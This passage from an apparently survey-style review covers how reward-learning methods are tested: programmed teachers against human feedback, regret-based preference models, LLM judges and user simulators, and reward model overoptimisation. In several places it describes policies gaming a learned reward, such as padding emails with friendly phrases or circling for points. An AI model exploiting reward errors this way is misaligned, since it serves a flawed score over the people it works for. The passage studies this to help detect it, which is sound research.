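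If people agree with each other and disagree with the program, they are probably not guessing. They may have a different idea of good standing from the one in the reward function, or the reward function may count something they cannot see. Metcalf and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, graded every robot with the same ground-truth reward that supplied the oracle's answers. If a crowd successfully taught a robot a different idea of standing, the robot would lose points for it. Part of the 36% may therefore reflect disagreement about the goal, and a panel of people comparing the finished robots could have shown how much.

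It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One robot ran, with both feet leaving the ground, although the crowd teaching it to walk had read a description of walking. In that case people do not seem to have got what they asked for.

The crowd also differs from an ordinary user. A majority vote among fifty people removes many individual mistakes, and someone training her own email assistant doesn't have that help. But some of the variation between participants was probably honest disagreement, which isn't a problem for a single user because she only has to be consistent with herself.

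### Ratings in place of comparisons

In a more recent test, from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight participants rated one clip at a time instead of comparing two. The paper introduces R4, which takes one clip from each rating category, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until its ranking matches the ratings.

Human ratings were quite different from simulated ones. The program sorted clips into categories by how much reward they had earned, with equal numbers in each. People used from 4 to 12 categories and sometimes put only one clip in a category. They frequently gave different ratings to clips that had earned almost the same reward. Still, on Reacher, a task where a simulated arm must touch a target and stay there, robots taught with simulated ratings did only slightly better than robots taught by people.

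The study also gives a little evidence that programmed teachers rank learning methods correctly. With human ratings, R4 beat an older rating method on both tasks tested. Its average reward was −27.7 against −44.6 on Reacher, and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper, the one-legged robot. R4 had also won on Reacher with simulated ratings, so human and simulated ratings gave the same ranking there, though this is only one pair of methods on one task. Metcalf and colleagues could not make this comparison because they used a single learning method throughout.

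People may have done so well partly because they knew what the researchers wanted. The instructions for Reacher told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast ones, and that staying near the target was better than touching it repeatedly, which was better than touching it once and leaving. Participants could also skip any clip they were unsure about. The instructions therefore contained much of a reward function, and nobody can give an email user similar guidance about her own taste.

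### Random and systematic errors

The usual way to make a programmed teacher more human is to add random errors. Random errors have a convenient property, which an analysis in the appendix to the R4 study makes explicit. Let c be the rating that a clip receives, μ the average rating it would receive if people rated it many times, and R the rank that the reward model predicts. The expected squared error is

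$$E[(R - c)^2] = (R - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The variance does not depend on the model, so the best the model can do is predict the average rating, μ. Suppose a clip deserves a 2 and raters give it 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average is 2, so the model learns the right value with enough ratings. If every rater gives the clip a 1 because the movement looks clumsy, the average is 1 and more ratings will not correct the error. R4 can therefore put clips in the right order even when individual ratings are often wrong, provided that better clips receive higher ratings on average.

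Much the same is true of comparisons. If someone answers wrongly at random 10% of the time, asking her the same question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to under 1%. Repetition doesn't help if she answers wrongly because the clip hides the information she needs, since she will give the same wrong answer each time.

Many human errors seem to be of this kind. The content of the short Qbert clips misled or confused people. Viewers also cannot see the joint forces that the standard robot rewards penalise. In cases like these, the chance of an error depends on features of the clip, such as its length or what the camera shows. The mistake-prone teacher in B-Pref is equally likely to err on every pair it judges. The teacher with random noise errs more on close pairs, which is more realistic, but its errors depend only on the difference in reward. Neither teacher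 consistently prefers a worse clip that looks better.

Metcalf and colleagues provide a rough test of whether random errors are the main problem with human answers. After the first round, they trained robots on the 100 pairs that people had agreed about most, which should have helped if random errors were the main problem. These robots did worse at standing and walking than robots trained on a random selection of pairs (0.55 against 0.66, and 0.56 against 0.87). They did slightly better at running (1.08 against 1.01), but that difference is within the normal variation between runs. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results of all, so random errors do some harm. Pairs that everyone agrees about may also be too easy for the robot to learn much from.

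Random errors can still do a lot of damage when there are few answers, as B-Pref showed. A programmed teacher with 10% random errors might therefore make a method look worse than it would with people, while leaving out the systematic errors that people make. These studies cannot show which effect is larger, because all three comparisons with people used an error-free program.

### What people judge when they watch a clip

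The programmed teachers in B-Pref share an assumption that has nothing to do with noise. Each one judges a clip by the reward earned inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and doubt that people judge clips this way. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

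$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

Here V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position. A clip has a regret of 0 if every action in it is the best available.

Take a delivery van that loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination. If it is n moves away, the best it can still do is −n. Two clips each begin five moves away and last two moves:

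- In clip A the van drives away from the destination and ends up seven moves from it. It earns −2, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.
- In clip B the van drives towards the destination and ends up three moves from it. It also earns −2, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.

A teacher that adds up rewards scores the two clips equally, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it picks each half the time. A teacher that goes by regret, with β = 1, picks clip B 98% of the time. Most people would surely pick B too.

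Knox and colleagues tested real people with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for every move. Paid online participants learned the rules, with points expressed as dollars, and then compared short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

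Regret predicted these answers better than partial return did. The average penalty, computed with the logarithmic rule that engineers use to fit reward models, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means regret gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. (These percentages are rough because some participants said they had no preference.) The difference is real, but both rules leave most of people's choices unexplained. Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to work out, and people need to know the best action to judge accurately by regret.

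The choice of rule mattered in practice mainly when there were few human answers. With 18 to 90 answers, a learner that assumed regret found a near-perfect policy more often than one that assumed partial return. With 180 or more, both always found one. But the researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial-return learner. Without those pairs, that learner did worse than moving at random.

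Programmed teachers hide this problem. If the teacher and the learner both use partial return, the learner's assumption about how the teacher judges is correct by construction, even if the teacher is programmed to make mistakes or declare ties. The test then overstates how well the learner would perform with people who judge differently.

A programmed teacher can also understate what people are able to teach if it compares clips by partial return, because those comparisons do not reveal the zero point of the reward scale. In the delivery game, changing the reward for each move from −1 to +1 would leave every answer the same, as long as the clips have equal length. But the best behaviour would change completely, because a van that gains a point per move should never arrive. Even an unlimited supply of these answers could not show which reward is correct. Knox and colleagues proved that answers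 based on regret could.

### Why the wrong assumption often works

If people do not judge clips by partial return, it is odd that methods which assume they do have worked with real people since 2017. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people answer according to regret but the learner treats their answers as based on sums of reward, it learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage is how much worse it is than the best action available.

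In the van example, each move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and each move away has an advantage of −2. Using these numbers as rewards still leads to the right behaviour, since the best action in every position has the highest value. It also makes learning easier, because the van no longer has to plan ahead. Mistaking advantages for rewards is therefore often harmless and can be helpful. Enduro may be an example, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking before it had earned any points, as they would if they were judging prospects.

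The explanation holds exactly only if the learner estimates the advantages without error. In practice, the learner may give the best action in some position a value slightly above 0. If the van can return to a position and collect a positive total on the way, it can earn more by driving in circles than by arriving. Knox and colleagues found a way to reduce this error and concluded that the mistaken assumption does little damage once the error is under control. But the teacher in these experiments was a program that answered by regret, so the results show only what would happen if people judged by regret.

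The same issue arises with chatbots. Companies usually ask people to compare single replies, then train the system as if the conversation ended there. A user might prefer an email draft that asks one clarifying question because the question will save three messages later. A programmed teacher that scored only the draft could mark it down.

How people judge may also depend on how researchers ask. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. Researchers could use this to make people's answers fit the learner's assumption, but in a test it also brings those answers closer to the program's. Participants in the delivery game learned the exact value of every event in dollars, and the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* saw the known score above each clip. Agreement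 between people and a program under such conditions is weak evidence about users who have their own goals.

### When a program is good enough

A programmed teacher is enough to find faults in a learning method that do not depend on who gives the answers, such as the one Freire and colleagues found in how the method chooses clips.

Researchers can also reasonably use a programmed teacher to choose among early versions of a method. Metcalf and colleagues conclude this because the crowd and the oracle matched closely until the last round of feedback, and the result on Reacher agrees. The choice is less safe if one method's advantage depends on the formula that generates the answers. A researcher can check this with little effort by rerunning the test with a teacher that breaks the learner's assumption, such as one that answers by regret, and seeing whether the same method wins.

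Results from programmed teachers are a poor guide to how good the final system will be or how many answers it will need. The studies with people give some idea of the usual error. On most of the robot tasks in 2017, human answers were between half as useful as an oracle's and equally useful. In 2024, robots trained on the crowd's answers performed 12% to 36% worse than those trained on the oracle's. These figures come from a handful of simulated robots and from older learning methods, so they are not a sound correction factor for an email assistant. In most of these cases the method did better with the oracle than with people, but it did worse with the oracle on Ant, on Enduro and in the first round of the crowd study.

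A programmed teacher is least adequate when the aim is to learn something that the ground-truth reward leaves out. Researchers cannot find the omission by collecting more answers from the program or by computing a score from the same reward. To find it, they need people to judge the finished system without being told what a good result looks like.

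## Can language models stand in for users?

A language model can read two email drafts and pick one, but a programmed teacher can choose between them only if someone has already written a formula for a good email. Researchers now use language models in place of people as simulated judges, which pick the better of two finished answers or score each one, and as user simulators, which write the person's side of a conversation from a description of what that person wants.

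Language models introduce different errors in each job. A judge that favours long emails will train an assistant to write long emails. A simulated user that states every wish in its first message will make an assistant look good at finding out what people want, even though the assistant didn't have to find anything out.

### Simulated judges

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to simulate human judges, so that they could compare training methods without paying people to label every experiment. A thousand comparisons cost about $300 from people and $6 from the simulated judges. To check the simulated judges, they compared them with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. Another crowdworker agreed with that vote 66% of the time, a pool of 13 simulated judges 65%, and one version of GPT-4 on its own 68%.

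Training on labels from a single GPT-4 judge gave misleading results, even though that judge looks like the best substitute for a person on these figures. When the researchers used human labels and trained harder against the resulting reward model, people liked the answers more up to a point and then less, which is called overoptimisation. There was no such decline with the GPT-4 judge's labels, so an engineer relying on that simulation would have trained for far too long. She would also have chosen the wrong method. In the simulation, the best method by a wide margin was to generate 1,024 answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, but people preferred the answers from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

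Dubois and colleagues reproduced the decline by making the judges less consistent. They used 13 judges, built from different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the answers at random. The random reversals alone seemed enough to cause some overoptimisation, but the effect was strongest when they were combined with the varied judges. The single GPT-4 judge had been far too predictable. A new label from it contradicted the majority of three others only about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

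Random errors average out only over many labels. When labels are limited, these errors leave the reward model with mistakes that training can exploit, so a simulation without random errors can miss a serious problem.

The noisy simulation ranked eleven systems much as people did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, or 0.94 for only the systems the researchers had trained themselves. Its win rates were less accurate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. GPT-4's answers beat those of a reference model 79% of the time according to the simulated judges and 70% according to people. PPO won 47% of the time when simulated judges supplied both the training labels and the final verdict, and 55% when people supplied both.

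However, the 16 people in this study were chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time. The tasks were also simple requests that needed a single reply.

### Imitating one person's judgements

A majority vote is the wrong target for an assistant that serves one person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can predict a particular person's judgements. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose A, B or neutral, making 4,200 judgements in total. Four language models then tried to predict each annotator's answers, given between one and eight of that annotator's earlier ones. In some tests, the models also received explanations that the annotator had recorded while watching a replay of the session, or a log of what the annotator had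 clicked on and for how long.

Without any examples, the models matched an annotator's answer 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing. The version the researchers recommend, with eight examples and the explanations, reached 58% and 56%. Explanations helped the most, and the click logs often made the predictions worse.

Part of this improvement came from using the right annotator's examples, which worked three to four percentage points better than somebody else's. But the method did not reliably beat always guessing that annotator's most frequent answer. A personal assistant would need to know an annotator's taste on the items where she disagreed with the majority, which were about a fifth of the total. On these items, the models predicted her answer correctly 36% to 37% of the time, barely better than chance.

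It is unclear how much better a model could do, because He and colleagues did not ask annotators to judge the same pairs again and so could not measure how often people agree with themselves. If an annotator would repeat only 70% of her answers, 58% is closer to the maximum than it looks. People who often chose neutral were especially hard to predict on helpfulness, and they may have had little preference for a model to learn.

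### A customer with a script

A user simulator is harder to check than a judge, because each message changes the rest of the conversation. Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, made language models work as customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline, with another language model as the customer. A task works like this:

1. The simulator receives an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and brief.
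2. The agent receives the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. It has to learn what Mei wants by talking to her.
3. When the simulator ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. Here the only change should be the return of the bottle.
4. The program also searches the agent's messages for the information the customer needed, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

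This is value learning only in a limited sense, since the agent learns what a customer wants within one conversation and keeps nothing for the next. The benchmark is useful because researchers can replace the simulator with a person and leave everything else unchanged.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers across all 165 tasks. Each task had three conversations, each with a different person. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, always with the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

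The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. The simulators were more cooperative than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. A person might open by asking for help with a return, whereas a simulator tends to supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, while simulators politely tried something else.

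Four simulators that other researchers had designed to imitate people erred in the opposite direction, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following their instructions. One, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Simulated users also tend to ask for everything at once outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or lessons with an assistant and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. This comparison is less controlled, because people and simulators did not always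 talk to the same assistants.

### Measuring how human a simulator is

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + 100\,(1 - \text{MAE})}{6}$$

The four D terms compare behaviour: style of communication, how much information each message contains, how the user handles uncertainty and clarification, and how she reacts when things go wrong. Each is an average over several features. If a feature occurs at rate M in the simulator's messages and H in people's, its score is

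$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For politeness, GPT-4o's 49% against 15.3% for people gives a score of about 48. A perfect match would give 100.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the ratings that people and the simulator gave to the same conversations.

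The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100. More capable language models were not consistently more humanlike.

Simulators with similar overall index scores can differ in ways that matter. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher on the index than GPT-4o, at 73.5 against 71.2, but its calibration error was 0.172, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote very unlike a customer, scoring 31.5 for style, but its calibration error was the lowest among the 16 simulators in the paper's main results and not far from the 0.081 between groups of people. Someone who only wants to predict how often an agent will succeed might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its lower index score.

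Making a simulator more human in one respect can make it worse in others. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings about real customers and ran it on 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better one may exist.

Simulators also rated the service too highly. Compared with people's ratings, GPT-5.1's were higher by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like the agent seemed and by 18% for overall quality, though slightly lower for task completion. Training may reduce such errors. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators matched people's ratings more closely than ordinary prompted ones did in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents.

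The automatic check also has problems. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed it, the human customer thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those that passed, the customer thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of these people may have missed an error in the database, but others probably got an acceptable result that differed from the only answer the benchmark counts as correct. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore a difference between scores that poorly reflect what customers think.

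### Which people, and which simulator?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the same benchmark to compare simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. On the 115 shop tasks, it succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Researchers could easily mistake this difference of almost 9 percentage points, which came from the choice of simulator alone, for an improvement in the agent.

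For the human study, the researchers ran each shop task five times with a simulated customer. They then picked three tasks that had failed in all five runs, three that had succeeded in one, and so on up to three that had succeeded in all five. Each participant completed four of these 18 tasks.

Success rates with the simulator were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, or 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The first error is probably due in part to how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that can do a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent may have been able to do some of the tasks it always failed with the simulator.

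The tasks were spread evenly over the levels, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50%. The table shows the success rate with people, followed by the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points across the six levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
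| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was almost exactly right, because errors on easier and harder tasks cancelled out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was about 11 points too high. This dialect gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. But they recruited only white speakers of the standard dialect and only Black speakers of the other, so the gap may reflect differences other than dialect. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had just 22 members. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

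Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people to determine whether the agent or the user had caused each failure. With simulators, they blamed the agent alone in 49% of cases and the user alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in about 24% and the user in 62%. A company that tested only with simulators would spend its time making its agent carry out requests more accurately, even though the agent would also need to handle vague or mistaken requests.

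But the experiment itself may have caused some of those user errors. Participants followed a script about somebody else's water bottle, and they could misread or forget part of it. A real customer can be vague about her own order, but she is less likely to forget what she came for. The agent might therefore do better with real customers than it did with these participants, which would make the simulators' high success rates less wrong than they appear. The study by Zhou and colleagues has the same weakness.

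### Simulated patients

A larger gap appeared in a medical experiment that compared language models alone, simulated users and real people on the same problems. That comparison makes the experiment relevant here, although it tested assistance rather than value learning. Doctors had set the right answers in advance, and no system had to infer what anyone wanted.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each person read up to two of ten short descriptions of a patient at home with symptoms, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

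When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. In a separate test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so the drop from the models' own performance was a little over half as large as it was with real people.

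Simulated patients did not help identify which scenarios would cause trouble. Scores with simulated patients had no relationship to people's scores on the same scenarios for naming conditions, and only a weak one for choosing the level of care. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none.

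The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out facts that the chatbot needed. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. An email assistant could have the first problem just as easily if its user never mentions that she and the recipient have fallen out.

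The participants were not ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the percentages describe older models, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing facts. The result is still a reason for caution about simulated users, because GPT-4o had the same descriptions as the participants and passed on much more of the relevant information.

### Training against a simulated user

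A user simulator may be useful for training an assistant even if it is a poor way to evaluate one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small language model against different simulators and then letting people use the trained models.

One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. The other was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, taken from a public collection called WildChat. The simulator was the only difference between the two training setups. In both, the assistant held conversations of up to five turns with the simulator, two other language models graded each conversation from 0 to 10, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to earn higher grades.

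In the human test, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At every turn, participants picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The table gives the grades on a scale of 0 to 100, and then the results with people.

| | Original assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
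|---|---|---|---|
| Grade when talking to the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Grade when talking to the WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's grade by 20 points in conversations with that same role-player, but people could not tell the trained assistant from the original. A researcher who tested the assistant only with the role-player would have reported a large success. Testing it with the other simulator would have given some warning, because the gain there was much smaller. Suh and colleagues suggest such cross-checks as a cheap substitute for some human testing.

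The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator did somewhat better with people than the original did. Its win rate against the original was plausibly between 54% and 62%. It also beat the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

The researchers also tried to improve the role-player by starting its conversations with real users' opening messages and giving it personalities, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which language models judge the responses, this raised the assistant's win rate over the original from 55.4% to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator. Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no clear benefit, but enlarging the WildChat simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench may favour that simulator because the benchmark's requests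 also come from WildChat, although the researchers kept them out of the training data. The researchers did not test the improved versions with people.

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator did much better at creative writing and editing than the one trained with the basic role-player, but not significantly better at maths or programming. This makes sense if a realistic user mainly teaches an assistant to respond to what people want, since the correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on who asks. The result is also encouraging for value learning, where open-ended tasks are the main concern.

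These results seem to conflict with those from τ-bench, where the specialised simulators did badly. UserLM-8B, which sometimes responded as if it were the agent, was also trained on WildChat. But a simulated τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script with order numbers and conditions, while a simulated user asking for help with a blog post needs only a general aim and natural reactions to drafts. Researchers should therefore test a simulator on the kind of conversation they plan to use it for.

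Realism did not help in the same way when Dubois and colleagues trained assistants on simulated judgements. People preferred the assistant trained with the noisy pool of judges, which had reproduced overoptimisation, to the reference model 43% of the time, no better than the 44% before this training. The assistant trained with the consistent GPT-4 judge, which had hidden the problem, won 50% of the time, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. A likely explanation is that noisy labels give the assistant less information to learn from, whereas varied user messages give it more situations to practise on. A team that wants to predict how training on human labels will go therefore needs judges as inconsistent as people, but a consistent judge is better for training an assistant on simulated labels.

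## Does a reward model that scores well still work when a system is trained on it?

Engineers usually test a reward model before they train a policy on it, because testing takes far less compute than training. The test is a benchmark of prompts, each with two answers, one of which people preferred or the experimenter knows is correct. The reward model scores each answer separately. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, so random guessing gives about 50%.

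RewardBench (2024) was the first benchmark of this kind. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and some of the rejected answers contain faults such as a bug in code. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced another, Preference Proxy Evaluations, built partly from 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The best reward model tested agreed with 66.6% of these votes. Much of the shortfall may be disagreement between people, since in the study by Dubois and colleagues a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

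Training searches for answers with high scores, so it can lead the policy to answers unlike any in the benchmark. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can be misleading for this reason. The simplest kind of search is best-of-n, in which the email assistant writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Even this may pick a draft that the reward model has overrated.

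Suppose a user compared email drafts that each had at most two friendly phrases, and she preferred the friendlier ones. The reward model might learn that each friendly phrase is worth a point. It could then predict her choices well on any benchmark built from similar drafts, but a policy trained on it would learn to write emails with ten friendly phrases.

### Why high scores disappoint

Some disappointment is unavoidable even if the reward model has no such blind spot. Let an answer's score S be its true quality Q plus an error Z:

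$$S = Q + Z$$

Assume that Q and Z are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Now take all the answers that score 4. Quality and error have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to be the larger part of the 4, and on average each contributes half. The expected quality of these answers is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for unequal variances:

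$$E[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have three times the variance of quality, an answer scoring 4 has an expected quality of 1. The errors average zero over all answers, but they are positive on average among high-scoring answers because a positive error raises an answer's score.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connected this rule to accuracy. Under the same assumptions, their formula simplifies to

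$$\text{real share of the score} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

When a reward model is 90% accurate, about 90% of the variance in its scores reflects true quality. That share falls to half at 75% accuracy, as in the example, and to about a fifth at 65%. Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, which nobody can observe. The 66.6% accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes is not comparable, because the votes themselves contain errors.

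This kind of disappointment is fairly harmless. The system turns out worse than the reward model predicts, but its expected quality always rises with the score, so training harder does not lower it.

### Rare but large errors

The result changes if the errors have heavier tails than quality does, meaning very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose both variances in the example are still 1, except that one answer in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

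| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

An ordinary answer almost never scores 8, so an answer that does nearly always has a large error, and its quality is about average. Choosing answers that score 8 over answers that score 4 now makes the results worse. With even heavier tails, the expected quality of the highest-scoring answers falls all the way back to the average.

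Only one pair in 500 contains an answer with a large error, so benchmark accuracy drops from 75% by less than 0.05 percentage points. But an engineer who draws 1,000 answers to a prompt has a 63% chance of drawing at least one with a large error.

The selected answers in the example are still average, so it does not explain how training could make a policy worse than it was at the start. That happens only if whatever causes the large errors also makes the answers worse, as the tenth friendly phrase does when it raises the score and spoils the email.

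### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues (not the team that tested the email assistant) measured how real quality rises and falls during training. This required far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

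They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

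The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes pull it down again. If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, quality under best-of-n peaks when the policy keeps the best of about 43 answers, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time it keeps the best of 180,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

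Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better answers and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. This is discouraging for training an email assistant on a few hundred comparisons from one user, although these reward models date from 2022 and had to handle every kind of request. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

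The curves show how far small models diverge from a large one, not from people. The large model's labels were always consistent, which made them easier to learn from. All the models also had the same basic design and may have shared some mistakes. If the policy exploited a shared mistake, the large model would have rewarded it too, and the measured peak would have come later than the true one. The general shape still seems to be real, because Dubois and colleagues found the same rise and fall when people both labelled the training data and judged the results.

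Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the length of the answers did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

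Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Allowing the policy to move further than the comparisons justify gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

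They checked this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, only slightly more than the 99.0% explained by log M alone. For the two larger reward models, the evidence favoured the square root more clearly. Under either formula, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. A language model, this time with 70 billion parameters, again supplied the true reward. The researchers selected or reweighted answers written in advance instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

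### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

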